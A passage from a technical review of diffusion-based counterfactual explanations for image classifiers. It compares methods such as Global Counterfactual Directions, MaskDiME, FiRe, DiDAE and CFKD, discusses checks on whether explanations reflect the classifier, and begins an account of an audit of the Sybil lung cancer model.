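7. For any new image, encode it, try 128 step sizes between 0 and 3 along one of these directions, and keep the decoded image with the lowest loss.

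The proxy takes the place of the gradients that the real classifier doesn't provide. It also saves computation, because a gradient through the real pipeline would have to pass back through 250 denoising steps.

The method needs only one photograph but many queries. In the researchers' tests, the loss stopped improving after about 8,000 variations, though 1,000 came close to the same loss. Each new image then takes another 128 queries to search over step sizes.

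The proxy is trained on hardly any codes near the source image, even though that is where it has to supply the gradient. In 512 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so with a radius of 4, which gave the lowest loss, more than 99% of the random vectors have a length between 3.96 and 4. The proxy probably learns the broad trend of the score across the region and not the local detail, which may partly explain why the direction also works on other people's faces.

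### A worked example

A code with only two numbers is enough to show how λ determines whether the decision flips. Suppose that the proxy predicts the score

f = 1.2 − 0.8·z₁ + 0.6·z₂

and that the source image is at the origin, where the score is 1.2. The gradient is (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. Moving a distance α against it leads to the point (0.8α, −0.6α), where the score is 1.2 − 0.64α − 0.36α, or 1.2 − α. If the perceptual distance is α², the loss is

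L(α) = 1.2 − α + λα²

and it is lowest at α = 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.25, the best step is α = 2. The score falls to −0.8, so the decision flips. With λ = 0.5, the best step is only α = 1, which leaves the score at 0.2 and the decision unchanged. The decision flips only if α exceeds 1.2, which requires a λ below about 0.42.

Sobieski and Biecek saw the same pattern on real faces. They settled on λ = 1 after finding that every value they tried from 0.0625 to 1 produced a flip, while 2 and 4 did not.

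The example also shows that the g-direction is not the only way to change the decision. Increasing z₁ alone would flip it after a distance of 1.5, and decreasing z₂ alone would do so after a distance of 2. The g-direction is the shortest route because it uses both. If z₁ stood for wrinkles and z₂ for hair colour, the edited face would change in both respects, and a viewer couldn't tell whether either change was enough by itself. (The score here is linear, so it has no curvature from which to find h-directions.)

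### How well one direction works

Sobieski and Biecek tested the method on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, with a classifier that predicts age and smiling. The autoencoder had been trained on FFHQ, a different face dataset. One g-direction, found from one source image, had a flip rate (the percentage of faces for which the decision changed) of 96.0% for age and 97.5% for smiling.

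Drastic edits can easily produce a high flip rate, so other metrics measure how much else changed. FID compares the edited images with real ones, and a separate network counts the facial attributes that differ between the original and the edit. The first figure in each cell is for age and the second for smiling.

| Method | Needs gradients | Flip rate (%) | FID | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
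| Global Counterfactual Directions | no | 96.0 / 97.5 | 9.5 / 7.3 | 4.5 / 2.8 |
| TiME | no | 89.9 / 97.1 | 20.9 / 11.0 | 4.2 / 3.0 |
| ACE (ℓ1 version) | yes | 95.0 / 95.0 | 5.3 / 3.2 | 1.5 / 1.6 |
| DiME | yes | 97.0 / 97.0 | 18.7 / 18.1 | 2.1 / 2.6 |

The method did better than TiME on six of eight measures for both tasks, with a generator about a sixth of the size. However, the result on one of the six, sFID, is doubtful. This measure compares the edits of some photographs with the originals of others, so that unchanged pixels don't improve the score. Sobieski and Biecek split the photographs into four parts instead of the usual two, so their sFID figures may not be comparable with those for other methods.

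ACE flipped about as many decisions while changing far fewer attributes (1.5 instead of 4.5 for age). An edit that changes four or five attributes is a poor explanation, even if it is realistic. Comparisons across papers also need some caution, because papers report different flip rates for the same method. For the ℓ2 version of ACE on the original CelebA, Sobieski and Biecek list 96.1% for smiling and 95.6% for age, whereas Guo and colleagues list 84.3% and 77.5%.

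The results on chest X-rays were more mixed. With an autoencoder trained on the CheXpert dataset, one g-direction per finding flipped 91.4% of decisions for lung opacity, 91.1% for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), 89.4% for support devices, 78.3% for atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) and 74.7% for lung lesions. For atelectasis, one of the h-directions flipped 99.2% of decisions, so the g-direction isn't always the most effective.

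The direction also depends on the source image. The researchers started from five different photographs and got an average flip rate of 96.4% for age, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, but each direction changed the eyes and chin differently. A single direction could also change different features in different people. One altered the skin and mouth in one woman but mostly the upper lip in two men, perhaps because older men in the data more often have moustaches.

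Many directions lower the classifier's score, as in the worked example, and the method finds one of them. This more modest conclusion fits the evidence better than Sobieski and Biecek's conclusion that the semantic code encodes the classifier's decision process as global directions. The three best h-directions for smiling flipped 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of decisions, so the directions aren't equally good. The flip rate of random directions, with the same search over step sizes, would be a useful baseline for these numbers.

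In an additional test, Sobieski and Biecek used the autoencoder trained on CelebA faces to edit ImageNet photographs, and it still changed 88% of decisions from banjo to acoustic guitar and 91% from military uniform to pyjamas. They take this as a sign that the method works on unfamiliar data, but the result is more worrying than they suggest, because an autoencoder trained almost entirely on faces is unlikely to have learned what distinguishes a guitar from a banjo. Some of the changed decisions may come from distortions that happen to affect the classifier, which raises the general problem of separating the classifier's behaviour from the generator's.

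Diffusion may not be essential either. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with StyleGAN-XL, a single-pass generator, g-directions flipped 76% of decisions on age and 92% on smiling. With ALAE, another autoencoder without diffusion, the figures were 71% and 98%. The images were less realistic, with FIDs between 14.9 and 27.2, and the edits changed around six attributes. The method seems to need a short code with meaningful directions, and the diffusion decoder improves the results.

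### Marking the pixels that mattered

An edit often changes parts of the picture that have no effect on the classifier. To filter these out, Sobieski and Biecek use the series of images x(1), …, x(m) that appears as one moves along a direction, from the original to an image whose predicted probability is near zero. Each pixel i gets the attribution

aᵢ = (xᵢ(1) − xᵢ(m)) / (m − 1) · sum over k of [f(x(k+1)) − f(x(k))] / [xᵢ(k+1) − xᵢ(k)]

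If a pixel doesn't change between two images, its term in the sum is zero. In one example, the edit that removed a smile also slightly changed a hair clip, the eyes and the nose. The attribution map highlighted the teeth and the tip of the nose, with almost no weight on the other changes.

The fraction inside the sum should estimate how sensitive the score is to pixel i, but all the pixels change at once, so each one gets credit for the whole change in score. If a pixel changes in equal steps, its attribution equals f(x(1)) − f(x(m)), the full drop in score, even if the classifier ignores that pixel. The contrast in the maps must therefore come from pixels that change unevenly. Sobieski and Biecek showed that the maps are more concise than a plain picture of the differences, but that doesn't mean they mark the right pixels. A better check would be to apply the edit only to the marked pixels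 and see whether the decision still flips.

### Restricting the edit to a region

Another way to avoid irrelevant changes is to forbid them, as Sobieski and colleagues do with region constraints. They give the example of a photograph that a classifier correctly labels as a jay. An earlier method changed the prediction to "bulbul", another kind of bird, by altering the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. The edit was realistic, but it is nearly impossible to tell which change mattered, so a viewer may settle on the explanation they expected.

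Their solution is to choose a region R in advance and require every pixel outside it to stay the same:

(1 − R) · x̃ = (1 − R) · x

where R is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. If only the head may change and the prediction flips, something about the head caused it. The Sybil audit also edits only a chosen part of each scan.

Sobieski and colleagues fill the region using an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, a relative of diffusion models that learns to turn a picture with a missing part into the complete picture without starting from pure noise. The classifier's input therefore includes the real surroundings throughout, which makes its gradients more reliable. At each step, the method computes the gradient on an estimate of the finished image, smooths it over time and uses it to guide the filling. The method also starts from a partly noised version of the original content to preserve some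 of its structure.

The region can be chosen using the classifier itself. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that requires access to the classifier's gradients, scores each pixel. Selecting individual pixels would give a scattered region, so the researchers add up the scores within small square cells and select the highest-scoring cells until they cover, for example, 10% of the image.

On ImageNet, the region-constrained edits worked much better than earlier methods. For changing zebras into sorrel horses and back, their flip rate was 94.7% with an FID of 8.0, compared with 81.0% and 67.7 for the ℓ2 version of ACE. COUT measures how the probabilities of the two classes change as the edit is added to the image bit by bit. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when a small part of the edit is enough to change the decision. The region-constrained edits scored 0.74, while the earlier methods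 all scored below zero.

People can also draw the region by hand to test a particular idea. A classifier changed its label from "cat" to "tiger" when either the paws or the snout alone took on a tiger's colouring. In a picture with two cucumbers, turning only one of them into a zucchini changed the label. An unconstrained edit would probably have changed both cucumbers, so it would not have shown that changing one was enough.

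Sobieski and colleagues go further and say that these edits allow causal conclusions about the classifier's reasoning. The edits do show that changing a region was enough to change the prediction, but not that the original prediction depended mainly on that region. Edits confined to random shapes, which covered 10–20% of the image and were chosen without using the classifier, still flipped 87.6% of decisions for zebras and sorrels and more than 96% for two pairs of cat classes. If editing almost any region can change the prediction, a successful flip is weak evidence that the classifier relied especially on the edited one. Comparing how large a change each region needs would be more informative than checking whether a flip is possible.

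### Adaptive masks and a fixed noise level

A region chosen in advance can't adapt as an edit spreads. A smile, for example, may begin at the lips and then involve the cheeks. MaskDiME, by Guo and colleagues, recomputes the region from the classifier's gradient at every denoising step. For smiling, it allows changes only in the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients, and a smaller mask within these determines what appears in the clean image. It is more than 30 times as fast as DiME because it replaces DiME's repeated denoising with the one-step estimate x̂₀.

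Strengthening the classifier's guidance and adding a mask both improve the images. On CelebA, the one-step estimate alone gave an FID of 95.8 and flipped 55% of decisions. A stronger gradient raised the flip rate to 100% and lowered the FID to 15.9, but left visible artefacts. A fixed mask lowered the FID to 4.2, and the adaptive one lowered it to 0.7. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the masks can be misplaced on datasets with many classes, where the gradients are noisy.

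They also acknowledge that FID is overly favorable to any method that leaves most pixels unchanged, because the edited photographs are then nearly identical to the originals. This effect appears large. For smiling on CelebA-HQ, FID fell from 18.1 with DiME to 2.5 with MaskDiME, but sFID fell only from 27.7 to 18.1. *CLEAR* (2026) also aims to preserve regions, using a flow model in latent space, judging by its full title.

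Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, abandoned the idea of moving through the noise levels at all. They mix the photograph with noise once and then edit this noisy image up to 15 times at the same level. After each edit, a separate model predicts the clean image in one step, and the classifier scores it. The process stops as soon as the target class reaches a probability of 85%, which avoids changes that the flip doesn't need. The best noise level for smiling was in the middle:

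| Share of noise | Flip rate (%) | FID | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.3 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 99.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 99.9 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 99.9 | 12.6 | 2.2 |

With little noise, the edit can't change the expression, and with a lot of noise, it also changes parts of the image that should stay the same. This fits Tinaz and colleagues' finding that the early, noisy steps determine a picture's layout. But Zeng and colleagues found the best noise level by trying several, without using any prior findings about the model's activations.

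FiRe is about three times as fast as MaskDiME and makes 1,000 explanations in just over six minutes. But it requires training the one-step model first, which took 12 hours on four graphics cards for CelebA-HQ.

### Editing one concept at a time

Restricting the edit to a region doesn't help when two concepts occupy the same place. Skin tone and wrinkles overlap, for instance, and a person's apparent gender affects the whole face. In these cases, it would be better to restrict the edit to a single concept.

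*DifCluE* (2025) offers several edits per class. It clusters the semantic codes of images within a class and trains a linear classifier to tell the clusters apart. The resulting directions lead to different versions of the target class, although a cluster may still combine several concepts.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use a dictionary of concepts instead. Their system, DiDAE, is a diffusion autoencoder whose encoder is an existing network such as CLIP. They leave the encoder unchanged and train only the diffusion decoder to generate an image from the encoder's embedding. The directions in the dictionary can come from labelled attributes, the main directions of variation or a sparse autoencoder.

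To explain a classifier, they first approximate it with a linear function of the embedding, P(z) = w·z + b. An edit of size δ along a dictionary direction v crosses the decision boundary of this approximation when

δ = −P(z) / (w·v)

In the worked example above, this gives 1.5 for z₁ and −2 for z₂, the change in each number that would flip the decision by itself. DiDAE moves the concept to the most extreme value seen in a set of validation images, rather than stopping exactly at the boundary. This makes the change visible without going beyond what the data support. No step needs a gradient from the classifier.

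On the blond-hair classifier, 58.9% of DiDAE's edits passed the test with a second classifier, slightly more than the 53.6% for an ordinary diffusion autoencoder. The two differed more in diversity. DiDAE scored 71.8 out of 100, while the ordinary autoencoder scored 0 because its two attempts made the same edit. SCE, a method that follows gradients, passed 96.5% of the time, but Bender and colleagues argue that many of its flips come from masks and textures that don't look like faces but fool both classifiers. SCE is also hundreds of times slower, making about 0.02 edits per second compared with 14 for DiDAE.

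They treat the ordinary autoencoder as a stand-in for Global Counterfactual Directions, reasoning that both produce one direction per classifier. This isn't quite fair, because the h-directions in Global Counterfactual Directions are meant to provide several. A direct comparison might show a smaller gap in diversity, although h-directions can still mix concepts, since orthogonal directions don't necessarily have separate meanings.

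DiDAE can also search a dictionary for the concepts that a classifier uses. For every promising entry, it decodes the edit, gives the image to the real classifier and checks that the intended concept changed. Bender and colleagues applied this to a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 entries that Biecek and two co-authors had trained on CLIP. Only four directions changed any decisions in this test. The first three altered the body of the car, the rail tracks and the graffiti, respectively. The classifier used DINOv3's features rather than CLIP's, so the dictionary and the classifier don't have to share a network. But the edits were less tidy than on faces, and changing the tracks often redrew the whole scene.

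A concept bottleneck model would make this search unnecessary. It first scores a list of named concepts and then computes its prediction from those scores alone, so the concept that has to change can be calculated before any image is generated. The diffusion model is then needed only to show that change in an image. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the guidance that such methods build on, in which the ordinary noise estimate keeps the image plausible and an added term moves it towards the target class. Most classifiers have no such bottleneck, so DiDAE has to take its concepts from elsewhere.

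### What the methods take from the diffusion model

DiME, ACE, MaskDiME, FiRe and the region-constrained method use a generator to produce realistic images. Using them requires knowing how denoising works and how much noise to add, but not what any layer or code represents. A better generator would improve them even if nobody understood it. In an ablation, Sobieski and colleagues replaced the Schrödinger bridge with three other ways of filling in missing regions. Flip rates stayed at 96% or above, and the main loss was in realism, with the FID for zebras and sorrels rising from 8 to 42 or more. TiME is a borderline case because it learns new text embeddings for Stable Diffusion but doesn't depend on any finding about how they are organised.

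Global Counterfactual Directions and *DifCluE* do depend on the finding that the semantic code has consistent directions. Using this code reduces the search from tens of thousands of pixel values to 512 numbers, which makes it possible to search without gradients, and lets one direction serve a whole dataset. These methods are therefore the best support in this area for the DeMeTeR hypothesis, although the results with StyleGAN-XL and ALAE suggest that the useful property belongs to compact codes in general.

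DiDAE relies even more on knowledge about representations, but that knowledge is about CLIP. Its dictionary describes directions in CLIP's embedding, and the diffusion model only turns the edited embedding into an image. DiDAE therefore supports the hypothesis less than Global Counterfactual Directions does, even though its explanations are easier to read. FiRe and MaskDiME, the methods with the highest flip rates and the most realistic faces, use no knowledge of the representation. So far, there is little evidence that understanding the diffusion model improves explanations when a classifier's gradients are available.

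## Checking that an explanation describes the classifier, and repairing what it finds

A diffusion model can only make changes it has learned to make, and it tends to change features together if they occurred together in its training data. An edited image that flips a classifier's decision may therefore show correlations the generator learned rather than features the classifier uses. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises this objection against all methods that train a generative model to produce their explanations. It is hard to tell whether the edited image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator learned about normal images, or an accident of the optimisation.

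A realistic edit is not, by itself, evidence that the edit describes a classifier, because a generator can make convincing edits without one. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) used a version of StyleGAN, with no classifier, to separate what two sets of medical images have in common from what is specific to each, then swap only the specific part. They report better counterfactuals than existing methods on three datasets.

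### Wrinkles and grey hair

Suppose a classifier scores how young a face looks as f = 1 − 2w, where w is the amount of wrinkles from 0 to 1, and answers "old" when the score is negative. The amount of grey hair, g, has no effect. The generator learned from photographs in which wrinkles and grey hair nearly always appeared together, so an ageing edit of size α sets both w and g to α. The decision flips once α exceeds 0.5. Because the edited face has both wrinkles and grey hair, a viewer would conclude that the classifier uses both.

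A second classifier that uses only hair, with f = 1 − 2g, would get the same edited image as its explanation. The two explanations would have the same flip rate and realism, even though the classifiers have nothing in common.

Whether the hair should change depends on the question. Older people often do have grey hair, so the combined edit is a fair way to find out how the classifier would classify this person at 70, but a poor way to find out which feature it uses. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) adds a causal model of the concepts, so that changing one concept also changes those that depend on it and leaves the others alone. But someone has to supply the causal model. In the framework's examples with faces, a language model helped to determine which concept causes which.

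Real generators do entangle features. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), standard tools often change the clothing or background when used to alter a smile, eye colour or hair. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* measured a related effect by using two diffusion methods to add beards to photographs of women, a rare combination in CelebA. One method succeeded on 75% of the photographs and the other on 1.3%, because the second closely follows the correlations in its training data. The paper presents the low rate as a strength because it keeps the images plausible, but it is a weakness in an audit. Someone checking how a classifier treats bearded women would get almost no images to test it with, and might mistake the lack of flips for robustness.

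### A classifier with random weights

The easiest check is to run the explanation method on a classifier that has learned nothing. If the edits still turn cheetahs into leopards, the information behind them must come from somewhere other than the classifier.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, included this check in an early large evaluation. They generated 92,400 images for seven classifiers, one with random weights. For their main comparison, they edited 300 ImageNet photographs per classifier towards a similar category, such as cheetah to leopard, and used other trained classifiers to test whether each result belonged to the target category.

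As one would hope, none of the edits flipped the random classifier, but the other classifiers assigned between 14% and 23% of the edited images to the target category. This happened because the method reduces noise by using the gradient of a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial perturbations, and rotating it until it lies within 30° of the explained classifier's gradient. Because images have so many pixels, a meaningless gradient is almost at right angles to the second classifier's gradient. The rotated gradient therefore still has about half its length (sin 30°) along the second classifier's original gradient. When Väth and colleagues removed the second classifier, the figures fell to 4% or less.

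The helper also influenced the explanations of classifiers that worked. For four of these, 90–99% of the edits flipped the decision, and the other classifiers agreed with the new category for 28–64% of the images. Without the helper, agreement dropped to 1–30%. Removing the helper left mostly adversarial edits, but keeping it meant that the edits partly showed what the helper had learned about leopards. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any edit that doesn't flip the decision of the classifier being explained. This would have removed every image made for the random classifier, but the remaining edits can still contain changes that came from the helper.

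### Random directions, other generators and restricted regions

Methods that search for a direction in a semantic code need a comparison with random directions of the same length, a control that takes little compute but is apparently rare. If the classifier's score is roughly linear in a code of 512 numbers, a random direction typically has only about 1/√512, or 4%, of its length along the direction that changes the score. It would need a step about 23 times as long to flip the decision, so random directions should flip the decision for very few images. If they flip nearly as many as the chosen direction, the classifier is probably reacting to distortions in the decoded images, or most of the images were already close to the boundary. Matching the edits by perceptual distance would be fairest, because equal steps in the code can change the picture by very different amounts.

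The next step is to repeat the explanation with a generator trained on different data. A feature that changes with both generators is more likely to be one of the classifier's reasons than a feature that changes with only one, but this agreement is convincing only if the two training sets have different correlations. In the example above, another collection of ordinary portraits wouldn't help, because wrinkles and grey hair go together there too. A generator trained on faces whose hair colour was unrelated to age could add wrinkles without grey hair, and the two classifiers would then get different explanations.

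Restricting the edit to one region can separate the two features without a new generator. If changes to the skin flip the decision and equally visible changes to the hair do not, the classifier relies on the skin. The comparison is necessary because Sobieski and colleagues found that edits inside random shapes also flipped most decisions.

### Planted shortcuts

These checks can expose a bad explanation, but they can't confirm a good one when nobody knows which features the classifier uses. Researchers can get around this by planting a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for the prediction. A good explanation of a classifier trained on that data should reveal the shortcut.

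*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) builds several such tests. In one, a copyright tag added to celebrity photographs correlates with smiling. In another, called Square, the label is the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background usually matches it and is easier to learn. A third uses Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, with tumours selected from one hospital and healthy tissue from another, so a classifier can recognise the hospital's staining instead of the cancer.

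They compared DiME, a faster version of it called FastDiME, ACE and their own method, SCE, which follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier. Besides the flip rate, they measured how many flips also occurred in an independently trained copy, and how much the edits helped to repair the classifier:

gain = (accuracy after repair − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

They measured accuracy on test data without the planted correlation. A gain of 100% would mean that repair removed every error. The results on the tissue images were:

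| Method | Flip rate (%) | Flips that also occur in the copy (%) | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | −3.8 |
| FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 16.3 |
| ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 7.0 |
| SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 22.0 |

The method with the highest flip rate made the classifier worse, and the one with the lowest improved it most. DiME's flip rate was similarly misleading on the copyright tag task. DiME flipped 88.5% of decisions, but only 12.4% of those flips occurred in the copy, and the gain was 3%, compared with 69.6% for SCE. On Square, DiME flipped 31.9% of decisions but scored zero on a measure of how often its edits changed the background, which the classifier relied on.

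Bender and colleagues designed both SCE and the measures, so SCE's good results on them are unsurprising. Their comparison is more persuasive as evidence against relying on flip rates than as a ranking of methods. SCE also depends heavily on the smoothed copy. Without it, SCE flipped only 2% of decisions on Square.

The DiDAE study by Bender and colleagues in 2026 extended this kind of test to six datasets with known shortcuts. In one, the task was to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats in ImageNet photographs, and the shortcut was the jet of water. A classifier trained on the ordinary photographs was at least 99.6% accurate, which left nothing to repair. They therefore restricted the training set to 1,406 photographs of fireboats with a jet and lifeboats without one, then searched DiDAE's dictionary for the features the resulting classifier relied on.

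The entry for water jets ranked first: changing it flipped a linear approximation of the classifier 444 times. After decoding, 109 of these edits flipped the real classifier, and in 92 of those the entry had also changed as intended. For an entry automatically labelled "hertfordshire", the count fell from 309 flips to 4. A direction that looks important in the latent space may therefore have little effect once the generator decodes the edit into an image, which is a reason to distrust any explanation tested only in the latent space.

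However, the researchers had used the same dictionary entry to select the training photographs, so they knew the dictionary contained the shortcut. The dictionary may have no entry for a real shortcut.

They also point out a weakness in the quality scores from both studies. The scores rely on other classifiers trained on similar data, which may share the original's blind spots. An adversarial pattern that fools all of them would count as a meaningful edit. They therefore give most weight to the gain, because a meaningless edit shouldn't teach the classifier anything useful.

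### Retraining on counterexamples

The fullest account of repair is *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025). Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. The method, counterfactual knowledge distillation or CFKD, works as follows:

1. Take a training image, for example of a blond woman, and use SCE to produce an edit that the classifier no longer calls blond.
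2. Show both images to a teacher, who decides whether the hair colour really changed.
3. If it didn't, perhaps because the edit only made the face look male, add the edited image to the training data with its original label, "blond".
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat.

Validation accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop, because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut. Bender and colleagues instead track how many new edits the teacher accepts as real changes. For the final score, they divide the test images into four groups, by class and by whether the shortcut feature is present, and average the accuracy over the groups. A classifier that relies only on the copyright tag would get two groups right and two wrong, for a score of 50%.

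The tests of CFKD used five datasets. The first four each have 1,000 training images and a correlation of 0.96 between shortcut and label. The fifth has 1,507 images of follicles from rat ovaries, collected with the chemical company BASF to study toxicity. Growing follicles differ from primordial ones in their layers of cells, but they are also usually larger, and classifying by size alone would be correct for about 82% of the images.

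The comparison included five other methods. DiffAug makes random variations of the images with the same diffusion model that SCE uses. GroupDRO trains for the group with the worst results, and DFR retrains the last layer on balanced groups. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the activations, and RR-ClArC penalises the classifier for being sensitive to it. Average group accuracy, in per cent, with the shortcut in brackets:

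| Task (shortcut) | No repair | DiffAug | GroupDRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (tag) | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour (hospital) | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicle (size) | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

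DiffAug, which uses the diffusion model but ignores the classifier, is the most informative comparison for the objection about generators. It made no difference on three datasets and little on Square. On the smiling task it gained about 12 points, while CFKD gained 28, so a good part of CFKD's improvement there may come from the generator alone. On the other datasets, the improvement must come from edits aimed at the classifier or from the teacher's labels.

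The teacher's labels matter a great deal. On a version of Square with a weaker correlation, a teacher who answered at random reduced the classifier's performance to chance. A human teacher improved it, and so did an automatic teacher that compared how much the image had changed inside and outside the valid region.

After the repair, the researchers generated new explanations. The explanations for the original classifiers had changed the background, the copyright tag or the size of the follicle, while the new ones changed the square, the facial expression or the cells inside the follicle. The edits changed when the classifier did, which is good evidence that the explanations depended on the classifier. In the example of wrinkles and grey hair, the edits would have stayed the same. The evidence is a few example images, though, rather than a count.

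### How far to trust the gains

Bender and colleagues say the comparison put CFKD at a disadvantage, because the other methods, apart from DiffAug, received perfect group labels. But in most experiments CFKD's teacher was an "oracle", a network trained on more data without the planted correlation. This is privileged information too, and anyone who had such a network could use it in place of the faulty classifier. CFKD improved classifiers even when there was no planted correlation to remove. The researchers suggest that it corrected other, unknown shortcuts, but the oracle may also have passed on knowledge unrelated to shortcuts. A human teacher avoids this problem, but the researchers tested one only on Square, where anyone can see the right answer.

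People would also need to label hundreds or thousands of image pairs. DiDAE needs only one label per direction in its dictionary, instead of one per image. On Square this worked as well as the oracle, with a gain of 80.1% compared with 79.2%. On blond hair the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9%, because one label covers a set of edits, some of which don't fit it.

The choice of explanation method matters as much as the choice of teacher. When the researchers replaced SCE with other methods on the tumour task, ACE left the accuracy at 55.3%, while FastDiME lowered it to 50.8% and DiME to 48.4%.

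Gains also vary widely between experiments. DiME's gain on Square was 9.3% in the first comparison of 2025 but averaged 69.1% over four runs in the DiDAE study by Bender and colleagues. ACE's gain averaged 38.8% in those four runs, with an equally large standard deviation. A gain from a single training run therefore deserves little confidence, and several of the results on faces and tissue come from single runs.

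### Where repair falls short

CFKD performed worse than RR-ClArC on tumours, and it helped less when the classifier started from a large pretrained encoder. With UNI, an encoder trained on tissue images, CFKD improved a linear classifier from 70.6% to 75.2%, while the much simpler DFR reached 73.6%. On blond hair, CFKD removed only about a quarter of the remaining error.

The gains from repair on natural photographs can be small in absolute terms. For the classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, training on edits of the rail tracks raised the average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The original classifier had misclassified only two of the 45 test photographs with tracks. The fireboat result is stronger because the improvement was mostly where it was expected, on photographs without a water jet. Accuracy on those rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, compared with a rise from 98.8%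 to 99.3% on photographs with one.

Researchers who know a shortcut's direction in an encoder could try removing it directly. Bender and Morik did this with a blond-hair classifier built on CLIP, and accuracy rose from 55.0% to 66.8%, compared with 72.3% for retraining on counterexamples. The difference was larger in the later DiDAE experiments, where removal gained 22.6% and retraining 70.6%. This is probably because the encoder stores the same concept along several directions, so removing one leaves the others, whereas editing an image changes them all. The result is mixed for the DeMeTeR hypothesis. Knowledge of a representation helped to find the shortcut, but the representation was CLIP's rather than a diffusion model's, and retraining on edited images worked better than changing the representation.

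*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared the repair methods again, with little data and strong shortcuts, and found CFKD the most consistent. Both researchers also helped develop CFKD, so this is not independent confirmation. They found that many of the other methods depend on group labels, which people can rarely provide and which an automatic tool often got wrong. The validation data also had too few images without the shortcut for choosing settings reliably. Earlier independent benchmarks, which did not include CFKD, gave mixed results, and ordinary training sometimes did as well as the specialised methods.

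CFKD also can't correct a shortcut that the generator never separates from the valid feature. Suppose an age classifier relies on grey hair instead of wrinkles, and the generator always adds both. The teacher sees that the person has aged and accepts every edit as a real change. No counterexample enters the training data, so the classifier keeps its shortcut. The method measures its success by the share of accepted edits, which in this case is 100%.

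## Auditing the Sybil lung cancer model with a diffusion model

Sybil is a network that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from a single CT scan. Sobieski and colleagues presented an audit of it at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, and this is the most complete example of using a diffusion model to examine another network. Nobody had planted a shortcut in Sybil, whereas in most of the repair experiments the researchers knew which shortcut they were looking for. The paper's acknowledgements list the National Science Centre's grant to DeMeTeR and a second grant from the Foundation for Polish Science.

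### What the accuracy figures left open

Regina Barzilay's group at MIT built Sybil, according to the Centre for Credible AI (2026), where Sobieski works. Sybil's only input is the patient's whole three-dimensional scan. A 3D convolutional network turns the scan into a grid of features. One branch then keeps the strongest features, while another weights the features by attention, which the developers trained to match regions that experts had outlined. Sybil outputs a base risk and, for each of the next six years, a cumulative risk. The audit uses the base risk, which correlates with the six yearly figures at about 0.9 or higher.

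The original paper, *Sybil* (2023), reported an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting cancer within one year on held-out scans from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), which also supplied the training data. On scans from two hospitals, the AUROCs were 0.86 and 0.94. *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* later found an AUROC of 0.89 for both women and men in 10,573 screening scans.

Sybil performed much worse on one group of patients, all of whom had persistent nodules, which are small lumps in the lung. Most nodules are harmless, but they are the main sign of early cancer. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* reported a one-year AUROC of only 0.666 for this group. Some patients' scans used a contrast agent, unlike the scans in Sybil's training data, but excluding these patients raised the AUROC only to 0.678.

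AUROC measures how well the scores rank people who develop cancer above people who don't. A network that assesses each nodule accurately would have a high AUROC, but so might one that only combines the presence of a nodule with signs of age and smoking damage. The poor result among patients who all had nodules is consistent with the second kind of network, though these patients may simply be harder to tell apart.

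*Can Deep Learning Enhance Low-Dose Chest CT Assessment of Lung Cancer Risk?* (Hall, 2025) describes a study of 18,057 people in which Sybil's one-year AUROC was 0.91, but its attention maps located tumours poorly. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* notes that Sybil's scores also change with slice thickness and other reconstruction settings, which have nothing to do with the patient's health.

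### A diffusion bridge that changes only one region

To test whether a nodule affects Sybil's score, the researchers removed it from the scan with a diffusion bridge, the kind of model that fills the chosen region in region-constrained counterfactuals. The bridge's forward process ends in a damaged version of the image, such as a scan with a hole in it, and the network learns to reverse the process.

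Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2025), in *System-Embedded Diffusion Bridge Models*, point out that earlier bridges add noise to the whole image, including the parts that were never missing. Their version adds noise only inside the hole:

xₜ = (1 − R) · x₀ + R · (αₜ · x₀ + √βₜ · ε)

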